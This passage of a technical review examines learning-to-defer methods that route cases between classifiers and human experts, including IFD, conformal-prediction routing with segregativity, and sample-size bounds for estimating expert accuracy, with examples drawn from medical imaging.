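$$\Phi_{\text{IFD}}=-\log q_y-L_y\,\mathbb{I}[\hat k=y]\,\log q_\perp,\qquad L_y=\max(0,\;\mu_y-\kappa\sigma_y)$$

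The constant $\kappa$ sets how heavily the loss discounts uncertain estimates. Without the discount, the system deferred too often. The last column of the table of records gives the weight on deferral when $\kappa=1$. If a training film shows pneumonia, the weight on deferring to the doctor described above is 0.73. If she had read only two pneumonias, both correctly, and pneumonia were still her best diagnosis, the weight would be 0.56.

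The reward applies only when the true label is the diagnosis the doctor is best at. A tumour film therefore adds no reason to defer to this doctor, even though she has read both of her tumour films correctly. A doctor with two equally strong specialities gets credit for only one, and which one may depend on chance in the context set.

*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* proves that the estimated best diagnosis will almost certainly be the true one if each diagnosis has enough films. With $K$ diagnoses, a tolerated failure rate of $\delta$ and an accuracy gap of $\Delta$ between the doctor's best diagnosis and the rest, enough means

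$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

The blood-cell data have eight classes and 120 context cases per expert, or 15 per class if evenly spread. With 15 cases per class and a failure rate of 5%, the bound covers only an expert whose best class is at least 88 percentage points ahead of the others. A gap of 30 points would need 129 cases per class. Bounds like this are pessimistic, and fewer cases will often be enough, but the proof offers little assurance for the number of context cases used in the tests.

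The loss also has a problem that more data would not fix. With perfect training, each diagnosis gets a share proportional to its own probability, and deferral gets a share proportional to $L_{\hat k}$ times the probability of the doctor's best diagnosis. On the example film, that is $0.73\times0.40=0.29$ for deferral against 0.50 for tumour, so the classifier keeps the film. Yet the doctor has an estimated 77% chance of reading it correctly ($0.50\times0.75+0.40\times0.83+0.10\times0.58$), compared with 50% for the classifier. Since $L_{\hat k}$ is always below 1, deferral always gets a smaller share than the most probable diagnosis, and a perfectly trained system would keep every film.

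A department can get around this by lowering the cut-off until the doctor receives as many films as there is capacity for, and the experiments vary the cut-off in the same way. Then only the order of the films matters, but the order is also wrong, because the doctor would get the obvious pneumonias first. Deferral's share is 0.73 of the top diagnosis's share on every film the classifier calls pneumonia, even when the classifier is 99% sure, but only 0.58 of it on the doubtful film above. So although the loss has the same form as Mozannar and Sontag's consistent one, their guarantee doesn't apply to it. The trained networks probably do better than this ideal solution, given their results, but the case for IFD has to rest on those results.

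### Using what is already known about a doctor

A new doctor may be able to say what she is good at, but an encoder has no obvious place for that information. IFD can include it in the prior by using her own estimate of her accuracy on each diagnosis to set $a_y$ and $b_y$. Her actual record then gradually outweighs that estimate.

A simple way to do this is to treat her statement as results on a number of imaginary films. If she says she is right on 90% of tumours and the department counts that as ten films, the prior is $\mathrm{Beta}(9,1)$. After she reads two real tumours correctly, her estimated accuracy is 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.08. With a uniform prior, it would be 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The system can therefore start using her speciality after very few films.

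If she is mistaken, the error takes a while to disappear. If she gets only 12 of her first 20 tumours right, the estimate is 0.70 with her prior and 0.59 with a uniform one. After 100 films, with 60 right, the estimate with her prior would still be 0.63. Doctors who overrate themselves would receive too many cases in the meantime, and the discount makes this worse, because a confident prior also shrinks the standard deviation. A department with no record of how well its doctors judge themselves should count such statements as two or three films rather than ten.

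Colleagues' records could also supply a prior, but using them would partly restore the population assumption. If nobody else at the hospital can read tumours, the prior would lower the estimated ability of a newcomer who can.

### Results with familiar and unfamiliar experts

The size of the benefit that Strong and colleagues report depends on the version of their paper. The February 2025 abstract covers six image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. When experts differ widely, it reports gains over the next best method of 1–16% for experts seen in training and 4–28% for unseen ones. The May version covers four medical datasets and describes 28% as the largest relative improvement. A relative gain of 28% could mean a rise from 50% to 64%, which is 14 percentage points, not 28.

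The gains in the 2026 version are much smaller. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* uses simulated experts on three medical datasets (HAM10000, blood cells and liver tumours). The methods performed about the same with "stable" specialists but differed with "variable" ones, whose accuracy changes sharply from class to class. The figures below are system accuracy with variable specialists, averaged over every possible share of deferred cases. "Inside" experts come from the training population, and "outside" experts have patterns of skill not found in that population.

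| Data set and experts | IFD | L2D-Pop, plain average | L2D-Pop, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, inside | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| HAM10000, outside | 77% | 73% | 73% |
| Blood cells, inside | 81% | 77% | 78% |
| Blood cells, outside | 80% | 74% | 74% |

L2D-Pop lost 3 to 5 points when the experts came from outside the population, and IFD lost 1 to 3, as the explanation about fixed positions predicts. But IFD was already 2 to 4 points ahead with experts from inside the population, where the shortcuts should work, so about half of its lead must have another source. One reason may be that counting right answers takes less data than training an encoder to recognise skill.

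The 2026 version also includes ImageNet-16H, the distorted photographs with real human answers. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the scores in Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on ImageNet-16H ID* and Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on ImageNet 16H OOD*. Each cell gives the accuracy with inside experts first and outside experts second:

| Noise level | IFD | L2D-Pop, plain average | L2D-Pop, attention |
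|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 76%, 76% | 75%, 74% | 72%, 73% |
| 110 | 72%, 71% | 69%, 68% | 68%, 67% |
| 125 | 64%, 66% | 62%, 63% | 59%, 61% |

IFD scored highest in every comparison, 1 to 3 points above the better form of L2D-Pop. It also made better use of people on the noisiest images, where outside experts were right on 74% of the cases IFD sent them, compared with 67% to 68% of the cases L2D-Pop sent them. A system with a fixed score for each expert did worst, 7 to 9 points below L2D-Pop with plain averaging, even though its test experts came from the training population.

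The human data don't show the failure that IFD was built to fix. L2D-Pop was about as accurate with outside experts as with inside ones, and slightly more accurate with outside experts at the highest noise level. Perhaps the outside group differed too little from the training group, or people sorting everyday photographs have no strong specialities. The evidence that fixed positions cause problems comes from simulated experts. With only 1,200 photographs at each noise level, a lead of 1 to 3 points could also be partly due to chance.

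### Differences within a diagnosis

Counting by diagnosis treats all films with the same true label as equally hard for the doctor. A radiologist who reads pneumonia well in adults and badly in children gets a single figure for both. The attention version of L2D-Pop can in principle do better because it gives more weight to past cases similar to the new one.

This could matter a lot in the CIFAR-100 test by Tailor and colleagues, where experts knew three of the five original classes in some broad groups. Suppose an expert is always right on those three classes and always wrong on the other two, while the classifier is right on 70% of every class. If the five classes are equally common, IFD estimates the expert's accuracy on the group at about 60%. Based on that estimate alone, it would send her nothing, and accuracy would stay at 70%. A perfect attention method would send her the three classes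 she knows and keep the rest, for an accuracy of 88%. IFD can also use the classifier's confidence on each image to pick out images that are hard for the classifier, but it can't pick out those that are easy for the expert.

Attention did not show this advantage in the 2026 medical tests, where it scored about the same as plain averaging. The simulated experts' accuracy varied from image to image, which should have favoured attention. On ImageNet-16H, it usually scored worse than averaging. A hundred or so context cases may be too few to reveal differences within a class unless those differences are very large, as they were in the CIFAR-100 test. If so, IFD's coarser estimates suit small context sets better, and attention becomes more attractive as a doctor's record grows.

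A department that already suspects a difference could count adult and child pneumonia separately. Ten pneumonia films might then split into five of each, and a score of 5 out of 5 gives an estimate of 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which is still usable. The deferral rule would also need to know which group a new film belongs to, which is easy when the groups differ by age but not when they differ by a subtle feature of the image.

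The proof of symmetry doesn't settle the choice either, because it covers only a consistent renaming of every class. It doesn't cover a neighbouring hospital that merges two diagnoses or splits one, or one where the doctors' skills change in a way that the classifier's do not. The symmetry also doesn't require giving up attention. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* suggests shuffling the class numbers at random during training, so that an encoder cannot rely on fixed positions, or building the symmetry into the encoder. Either might let attention still use individual images without the shortcuts, but the paper leaves both for future work.

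## Replacing experts without retraining

L2D-Pop and IFD can both add a new doctor without retraining, but both need a deferral rule that is trained beforehand and retrained if the hospital replaces its classifier. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that needs no trained deferral rule. It uses the probabilities from an existing, unchanged classifier to list the plausible labels for each case. The classifier answers if the list has one label, and if it has several, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart.

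### Making the list

The lists come from conformal prediction, the technique that Verma and colleagues used to choose committees of experts. Here it chooses labels. It needs some held-out cases, with known true labels, that the classifier never saw in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the steps. Each held-out case gets a score, which is one minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label. The score is near 0 if the classifier was confidently right and near 1 if it was badly wrong. With $n$ held-out cases and a tolerated miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting up from the smallest. The list for a new case $x$ is then

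$$C(x)=\{\,y:\;1-p_y(x)\le \hat q\,\}$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $y$.

Suppose a department holds back 99 films and wants the list to contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time. The threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. A film with 0.97 for pneumonia gets a list containing only pneumonia. A film with 0.50 for tumour, 0.40 for pneumonia and 0.10 for normal gets a list containing tumour and pneumonia.

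This works because a new film from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when its score joins the other 99. It therefore has a 95% chance of ranking in the first 95, in which case its true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor classifier gets longer lists. Papers on conformal prediction call the 95% "coverage", which is different from the share of cases a classifier keeps.

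### What the 95% does not promise

The rate is an average over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups of people, one nine times as large as the other. If the lists always contain the true label for the large group and never for the small one, the overall rate is still 90%. A department can set a separate threshold for each group, but only for groups it identifies in advance.

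The rate also depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones. For example, a threshold set on skin images from dermatoscopes carries no guarantee for smartphone photographs. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), the usual guarantee may also fail when human annotators disagree about the true label, and it is better to calibrate with several people's labels for each case.

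For deferral, the most important gap concerns the one-label lists, since those are the cases no person will see. A 5% miss rate over all lists does not mean a 5% error rate on these. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out the true figure for two classes:

$$\text{error rate on one-label lists}=\frac{\alpha-\text{share of empty lists}}{\text{share of one-label lists}}$$

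With two classes, a two-label list always contains the right label, so only shorter lists can miss. If 40% of films get a one-label list and none gets an empty one, a 5% miss rate means the classifier is wrong on 12.5% of the films it keeps. With more than two classes, longer lists can also miss, so the formula gives only an upper limit on that error rate.

*Act or Defer*, from Zitnik Lab, a biomedical group at Harvard, tests methods for predicting whether brain tumours carry a mutation in the IDH gene, with a limit of 5% wrong among the tumours called mutant. Ordinary conformal prediction got 9.6% of these calls wrong. The lab's method, StratCP, got 4.6% wrong by controlling errors among the selected patients directly. StratCP needs labelled calibration cases but no retraining of the classifier, so a hospital could use it in place of the one-label test.

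None of these guarantees covers the expert's answers. Once a film goes to a doctor, the chance of a correct answer depends on her, so a 95% list rate does not mean the system is right 95% of the time.

### Choosing an expert for the list

Bary and colleagues rank experts by a score they call *segregativity*. It uses only those past cases where the true label and the expert's answer were both on the current list, and it is the share of them she got right:

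$$\varsigma_k(C)=\frac{\text{expert } k\text{'s correct answers on cases with true label in } C}{\text{expert } k\text{'s answers with both answer and true label in } C}$$

Suppose two experts have each sorted 60 photographs, 20 of each animal, with these results:

| True label | A: cat | A: dog | A: horse | B: cat | B: dog | B: horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 14 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
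| Dog | 6 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

A is right on 48 of the 60 and B on 44, so a rule based on overall accuracy would always choose A. If the list for a new photograph is cat and dog, only the four cells for those two animals count. A's segregativity is $28/40$, or 70%, and B's is $32/34$, or 94%, so the photograph goes to B.

B's 94% overstates her accuracy because the score leaves out the six cats and dogs she called horses. She was right on 32 of the 40, or 80%. She is still the better choice here, but the omission can make the score favor the worse expert. If she had mislabeled eight cats and eight dogs as horses, and got 11 of each right, her segregativity would be $22/24$, or 92%. She would still get the photograph, although she would be right on 55% of cats and dogs to A's 70%. The score would be fairer if experts had to choose from the list, but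 in the experiments below, the people had chosen from all the classes and never saw a list.

A list can also be empty if no label is probable enough to meet a strict threshold. The case then goes to the expert with the best overall accuracy. Ties are common when records are short, and the department can break them either at random, to spread the work, or by picking the cheapest expert.

### When the team changes

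A new expert has to answer some cases with known labels, and her answers fill in her table. The cases can differ from those her colleagues answered, and nobody has to retrain anything. When an expert leaves, the department deletes her table. If the hospital buys a new classifier, it has to recompute the threshold on held-out cases, but the experts' tables remain valid.

The setting $\alpha$ may still need to change when the experts do. A small $\alpha$ makes lists longer and sends more cases to people, so the best value depends on how good the people are. In tests by Bary and colleagues, the best value rose when the experts got worse. A department that replaced a strong team with a weak one but kept its old $\alpha$ would therefore defer too much. Finding a better value takes cases with both true labels and answers from the new team.

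### Results on photographs

Bary and colleagues used CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H and treated every annotator as a separate expert. For each CIFAR-10H image, the system chose among the 47 to 63 people who had labelled it and used the chosen person's recorded answer. Each expert's table came from all of that person's other answers, about 20 per class. The tests used three ready-made classifiers and three ways of scoring labels, with 1,000 images for calibration and the remaining 9,000 for testing.

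The best result, 99.57%, came from a classifier that was right 92.39% of the time on its own:

| Who answers | System accuracy | Images sent to people | Average per person consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 92.39% | 0 | |
| Most accurate person available, every image | 98.95% | 9,000 | 49.0 |
| Lists, then a random person | 96.91% | 2,364 | 1.5 |
| Lists, then the most accurate person | 99.03% | 5,991 | 35.9 |
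| Lists, then the highest segregativity | 99.57% | 5,645 | 4.3 |

Segregativity raised accuracy by about half a percentage point over sending doubtful images to the most accurate person. Accuracy was already close to 100%, so this gain cut the errors by more than half.

The claim that the method reduces expert workload by up to 11 times refers to the average number of images per person, which falls from 49.0 to 4.3 (last column). Most of that reduction came from spreading the work over about 1,300 people instead of about 180. The total number of images that people had to label fell by only 37%. A hospital with three radiologists couldn't spread the work over more people, so the method would save them only a little over a third of their readings.

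The amount of work was also hard to predict. The 5,645 is an average over 20 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1,910. This run used an $\alpha$ of 0.014, so the threshold depended on the dozen or so worst scores among the 1,000 calibration images, which is probably why it varied so much between splits.

On ImageNet-16H the system reached 99.40%, while the classifier alone reached 99.14%. The system sent about 4 of the 200 test images to people. This result provides almost no evidence about deferral, because the improvement amounts to half an image per test and the people had seen distorted photographs while the classifier saw the clean originals.

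For both data sets, Bary and colleagues tried well over a hundred values of $\alpha$ and reported the highest accuracy. A hospital would have to choose $\alpha$ before seeing the results. Picking the best value afterwards probably makes little difference on 9,000 images, but on 200 it could account for some of the half-image gain.

Harder tasks are likely to give lower figures. The CIFAR-10H annotators were right 94.87% of the time on average, and the system could pick from about fifty of them for each image. Few specialist tasks have people that accurate, or that many of them. Lists also get longer as the classifier gets less certain. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, used smartphone photographs to test a skin-lesion classifier developed on dermatoscope images. Its F1 score,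 which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 74% to 55%, averaged across the four classes. The conformal lists also became less efficient, which usually means longer, so this routing rule would probably send more of the photographs to a dermatologist.

### Weaker experts and shorter records

To test weaker teams, Bary and colleagues removed the most accurate annotators in steps. With only the least accurate quarter of the CIFAR-10H annotators left, every method did worse, but their method's lead over the best available person grew from 0.39 to 3.03 points. This makes sense because the classifier contributes more when the people are closer to its own level. On ImageNet-16H, removing the best fifth of the annotators changed little because the system was hardly using them.

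Shorter records reduced accuracy more. Bary and colleagues cut each CIFAR-10H expert's record to between 5 and 20 answers per class. In the configuration they plot, accuracy fell below that of the best available person at around 15 answers per class, or 150 in all. They note that this comparison is harsh, because nobody could identify the best person for each image without long records. Still, at two minutes per film, 150 answers would take an expert five hours, three times as long as L2D-Pop's context set of 50.

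When records are short, experts can get perfect scores by luck. With 5 answers per class, a list of two labels leaves at most ten relevant answers per expert. Someone who tells the two apart 85% of the time has a 20% chance of getting all ten right. Among fifty such people, about ten would have perfect scores, and the system could not distinguish them from someone who is almost never wrong. With 20 answers per class, a perfect score by luck would be rare. Unlike IFD, segregativity has no discount for small samples, though adding one would be easy.

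### What a trained rule can do better

Bary and colleagues did not compare their method with any trained deferral system, so the question in their title remains open. Training should help in at least three places.

One is the classifier itself, which stays as it was and, as in two-stage training, cannot adapt to the doctors' strengths.

Tables of labels, like IFD's estimates, also don't show how an expert's accuracy varies within a class. Bary and colleagues mention dialect in hate-speech detection, where a moderator may understand one dialect well and another badly. A rule trained on the posts themselves could learn this variation.

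The third loss may matter most in practice. A trained rule compares the classifier with the expert, but this method defers whenever the list has more than one diagnosis, even if the expert is worse. On the film from the first section, the classifier is right 70% of the time and doctor A 60%. If A is alone on duty and the list includes a second diagnosis, the film goes to her, and accuracy on such films falls by ten percentage points.

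In *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026) argue that deferring on the classifier's uncertainty alone wastes expert time on inherently ambiguous inputs. If a photograph is so blurred that people split evenly between cat and dog, even the best expert can only guess. Their method uses several independent labels per calibration case to estimate how much of the expected error an expert could remove, and defers only if that exceeds the cost of asking. It can also decline to answer, and it adapts without retraining when that cost changes. But it assumes that the expert is better than the classifier on all inputs, which rules out most specialists, and Peale and colleagues expect little benefit when most of the cases that confuse the classifier are also ambiguous for people.

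## How many labels it takes to learn where an expert is reliable

Every method so far needs some record of which cases each expert got right. To build it, a department pays for one true label per case, however many experts it has, and for a separate set of answers from each expert. For 20 experts and 50,000 training cases, a full table holds 50,000 true labels and one million expert answers. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, point out that having every expert answer every case defeats the purpose of deferral, which is to use experts sparingly.

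A true label often takes more work than one expert's answer. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, three pathologists each read 240 biopsy slides, 720 readings in all, and then held several meetings to agree on the diagnoses. At three readings per label, labelling 50,000 cases takes 150,000 readings, far fewer than the million needed for the experts' answers. But for a single newcomer, answering 200 unlabelled films takes 200 readings, while labelling them takes 600.

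### From a margin of error to a number of answers

A department can do without the full table if it only wants to know where each expert is reliable. It can divide its cases into competence regions, such as diagnoses or groups of similar films, and estimate each expert's accuracy in each region from a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is always enough. If an expert's true accuracy in a region is $p$, and she answers a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independently drawn cases correctly, then

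$$P\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Let $\delta$ be the chance of a larger error that the department will accept. Setting the right-hand side to at most $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

An estimate within 10 points at 95% confidence requires $3.69/0.02$, or 185 answers. Twenty experts and ten regions make 200 estimates, which need 37,000 answers. Each estimate still has up to a 5% chance of being off by more than 10 points, so the expected number of such errors is up to ten. To be 95% confident that all 200 estimates are within 10 points, the department divides $\delta$ by 200, which raises the requirement to 450 answers per estimate.

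| Target | Answers per expert and region | Total for 200 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 points, each at 95% | 47 | 9,400 |
| Within 10 points, each at 95% | 185 | 37,000 |
| Within 10 points, all together at 95% | 450 | 90,000 |
| Within 5 points, each at 95% | 738 | 147,600 |

Even 90,000 answers fill only 9% of the full table. The department needs 1,850 true labels if all 20 experts read the same 185 cases in each region, and 37,000 if each expert reads a separate sample.

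These figures are conservative because the inequality has to hold for any accuracy. The usual normal approximation gives about 96 answers for an expert who is right half the time and about 35 for one who is right 90% of the time, because the second expert's results vary less.

Estimating accuracies is only part of learning a deferral rule, but the theory for the whole task has a similar shape. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, showed that if experts answer a random sample of cases, a number of answers proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to bring the system's error within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes a little over four times as many answers. That result is for minimising the error count directly. For training with the softmax loss, their guarantee needs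 a number that grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about sixteen times as many. (If some rule makes no errors at all and the system can choose which cases to ask about, the number grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.)

Mozannar and Sontag had earlier proved a bound that includes twice the Hoeffding margin, plus terms for how flexible the classifier and the deferral rule are. One of these terms depends on how many mistakes the expert made. With 1,000 answers from a doctor who is right 95% of the time, it is as large as if the department had fitted the rule to 25 cases. Charusaie and colleagues capped this term at the doctor's error rate, which makes sense because there is little to learn about where a doctor is wrong if she rarely is.

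In experiments on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of simulated expert, the better training method also depended on how many of the labelled images had expert answers. When all 2,000 training images had them, Mozannar and Sontag's joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for separate models of the classifier's and the expert's confidence. Charusaie and colleagues found that two-stage training did better when most images had a true label but no expert answer, because the classifier could learn from all the images.

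### What raises or lowers the number

A department often needs to know only which expert is better, not each expert's accuracy to within 10 points. Suppose two experts read the same $n$ cases and their true accuracies differ by $\Delta$. By the same inequality, the chance that the worse one scores at least as well is at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. Picking the better one with 95% confidence then takes 67 cases for a gap of 30 points, 600 for 10 points and about 2,400 for 5. A department can usually stop well short of 2,400, because choosing the wrong expert would lower its accuracy in that region by only 5 points.

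Finding enough examples from a rare region can also take many more labels than there are examples. If a diagnosis makes up 2% of films, collecting 185 examples means going through about 9,250 films and establishing the true label of each one to find out whether it belongs. A group of similar-looking films is much easier to fill, since software can pick them out without any labels.

Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, calculated how many screening mammograms a typical radiologist must read to show, with 95% confidence, that their performance is acceptable. It takes 120 for the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, but 2,770 for the cancer detection rate, because a typical radiologist finds only 4.4 cancers per thousand women and the minimum acceptable rate is 2.4. The average American radiologist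 in their figures reads 1,777 mammograms a year. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 461,000 for the cancer detection rate. It is a poor guide to rates this close to zero because, unlike the interval Burnside and colleagues used, it does not narrow for rare events.

To measure a radiologist's accuracy on cancers, which even the detection rate does not capture, a department needs mammograms of women who have cancer. At six cancers per thousand women, getting 185 such cases would take about 31,000 mammograms, or more than 17 years of an average radiologist's work.

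Burnside and colleagues also followed four real radiologists for three years. Only 5 of the 12 yearly detection rates were clearly acceptable, and two of the four radiologists had a year below the minimum. When the three years were combined, all four were clearly acceptable, but a combined rate is a weaker measure of current skill. They suggest testing radiologists whose performance is in doubt on a set of cases with more cancers than usual, but warn that people may read differently in a test.

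Short records can give experts perfect scores by luck, and they also make experts look more different than they are. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Without AI help, the radiologists' sensitivity (the share of positive cases they caught) ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%, but the middle half lay within about 15 points of each other. Most radiologists had read only 30 cases unaided, so a condition present in 10% of films would have turned up about three times. To allow for this, Yu and colleagues pulled the individual figures towards the group average when estimating how much AI helped each radiologist.

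The same adjustment can reduce the number of expert answers needed. A department can treat the group's average as results on extra, imaginary films, as in IFD's prior. If a doctor gets 6 of 10 films right and her colleagues' average of 80% counts as 20 more films, her estimated accuracy is 73%. This helps if she is about as accurate as her colleagues and was unlucky on those ten films. If she is right only 60% of the time, the estimate is 13 points too high, and the system will send her films it shouldn't.

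If all 20 experts were identical, 1,850 answers would be enough instead of 37,000. But it is hard to know which experts are alike, and years of service may be a bad guide. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, which covers 106,093 screens, radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and experience was not correlated with their detection rate or with how often they referred women for further tests.

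### Choosing the regions

Overall accuracy requires only one estimate per expert, but it can hide the differences a deferral rule needs. *Comparison of Ophthalmologists versus Dermatologists for the Diagnosis and Management* reports on 79 pigmented lesions around the eye. Ophthalmologists were right 63.5% of the time and dermatologists 66.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. But ophthalmologists caught 33.3% of the melanomas and dermatologists 46.9%.

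Finer regions show more of the variation in an expert's accuracy but require more answers from the expert. Suppose a doctor is right on 90% of pneumonia films in adults and 50% in children, the two kinds of film are equally common, and the classifier is right on 75% of both. If the department treats all the films as one region, her accuracy is 70%, so the classifier keeps every film and the department gets 75% right. If it treats adults and children as separate regions, she takes the adults and the department gets 82.5% right, but it has to collect twice as many answers to keep the same margin of error in each region. With a fixed 1,850 answers per expert, the margin is 10 points in each of ten equally common regions, or 20 points in each of forty.

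*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the extra error from coarse regions is at most the average gap between an expert's error rate on a case and her error rate over its region, using the expert and region with the largest gap for each case. Here that limit is 20 points, and the actual loss is 7.5 points. The limit leaves out sampling error because it assumes the department knows each region's average exactly.

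The most obvious regions are the true classes, and they have an awkward flaw. Nobody knows the true class of a new case when the system has to route it. The system can only average over the possibilities, using the classifier's probabilities and the expert's accuracy $a_k$ on each class:

$$P(m=y\mid x)\approx\sum_k P(y=k\mid x)\,a_k$$

In *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven dermatologists judged from images whether 184 melanomas had grown into the deeper skin. They correctly judged 57.5% of the melanomas that had not and 81.7% of those that had. If a classifier gives each possibility a 50% chance, the formula predicts that a dermatologist will be right 69.6% of the time.

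That prediction is probably too optimistic. Among the invasive melanomas, the dermatologists were right on 60.2% of the thinnest and on every one thicker than a millimetre. The lesions that leave a classifier undecided are likely to be thin, and using 60.2% instead of 81.7% lowers the prediction to 58.9%. Thickness would be an excellent way to define a region, but a pathologist measures it after a surgeon has removed the lesion. The perfect score is also less certain than it looks, because for melanomas over 4 mm it rests on 35 answers about only five lesions, and the seven answers about each lesion are not independent.

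A department can avoid the problem if it sorts the expert's record by the class that the classifier predicts, which it knows in advance. It then has to sort the record again whenever the classifier changes.

Grouping similar cases avoids the problem. Jitkrittum and colleagues, whose experts are language models, first group many unlabelled cases by similarity. They then use a small labelled set to estimate each expert's error rate in each group, and assign each new case to the nearest group. A new expert only has to answer the cases in the labelled set. A variation lets a case belong partly to several groups, with weights learned from earlier experts' right and wrong answers.

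Another option is to define a new region for each case, made up of the most similar past cases. Research on choosing among trained classifiers calls this a "region of competence". With seven neighbours, Hoeffding's margin is 51 points, which is close to useless. With 185, many of the neighbours may not resemble the new case much. According to *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection* (2018), how these methods define the region limits their performance. Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren (2018), in *A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter*, say that noise in the regions left most such systems no better than using the same classifiers for every case. In tests by Jitkrittum and colleagues, clusters gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than nearest neighbours. Those tests used language models, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so the result could be different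 for human experts with shorter records.

A learned predictor estimates from each case whether the expert will be right, without dividing the data into fixed regions, so answers in one part of the data inform estimates in another. But it needs examples of the expert's mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag fitted a predictor to 5,000 answers from an annotator who was right 95% of the time. That left only about 240 mistakes to learn from, of which about 11 would have been on horses.

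With a few dozen answers per expert, predicted classes or a handful of clusters are the sensible choice. A learned predictor becomes worth trying when each expert has hundreds of recorded mistakes.

### Old records and how the cases got there

Hoeffding's inequality may not apply to the thousands of old readings that most hospitals already hold, even though using them might avoid the cost of new ones. The inequality assumes a random sample, but somebody chose which doctor read each film in the archive.

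Suppose 80% of the films in a region are easy and the rest are hard. Doctor B reads 95% of the easy films and 60% of the hard ones correctly, so her accuracy over the region is 88%. An old triage system sent her every hard film and one in eight of the easy ones, so out of 1,000 films she read 200 hard and 100 easy. She got 215 of those 300 right, or 72%. More films from the same system would make this estimate more precise, but it would stay near 72%.

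The department can correct this by counting each easy film eight times, which brings the estimate back to 88%. This requires knowing how likely each film was to reach B, and every kind of film must have had some chance of reaching B. If the old system chose films by the classifier's confidence, splitting the regions by confidence also works. Neither method helps if a colleague passed films to B because of something in the patient's notes that was not recorded in the database.

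Missing true labels, such as those of the purchases a shop blocks, cause a further bias. Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 purchases and blocks 50, and 10 of the 950 she accepts turn out to be fraud. She was right on 940 and wrong on 10, and nobody knows about the other 50, so her accuracy is between 94% and 99%. Leitão and colleagues note that the accepted purchases still carry a useful signal. This is true for overall accuracy, but the accepted purchases give very little information about how much of the fraud she caught, which could be anywhere from none, if no blocked purchase was fraudulent, to 83%, if all 50 were.

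Reweighting rarely corrects such records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that people find some cases so clear that they always make the decision that hides the outcome. If every analyst would block a certain kind of purchase, no purchase of that kind gets a true label, so there are no labeled examples to give extra weight to.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system has to estimate the model's reliability rather than the expert's. A language model answers some queries and defers others, and the system receives the true label only for the deferred ones, after an expert has worked through the queue. It uses those labels to estimate how accurate the model is at each confidence level. If the system stopped deferring at some level, it would get no more evidence about the model's accuracy there.

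### When the true label is an opinion

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, compared 6,900 readings with a reference diagnosis set by three pathologists. Overall, 75.3% of readings matched the reference. The pathologist Andrew Beck, in *Progress in Medicine* (2015), reports that agreement was 96% for invasive cancer and 48% for atypia, a benign condition with abnormal cells. This difference seems to be a strong reason to measure accuracy separately for each class. But Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose difficult slides, which they caution may have exaggerated the error rate.

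The panel's reference diagnoses may also be unreliable. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a comparison in which pathologists re-read slides they had diagnosed six months earlier. They agreed with their own first reading on 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypias. If a pathologist's two readings of the same atypia slide match only about half the time, 48% agreement with a panel is a poor measure of her accuracy.

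With two possible labels, the effect is easy to calculate. If an expert is right with probability $a$, the reference is right with probability $r$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$ar+(1-a)(1-r)$$

If an expert is scored against another person's labels on yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time with independent mistakes, the expert appears to be right 82% of the time. If they had the same training and always make the same mistakes, she appears to be right 100% of the time. The estimate can therefore be anywhere from 8 points too low to 10 points too high, and collecting more answers does not reduce this error.

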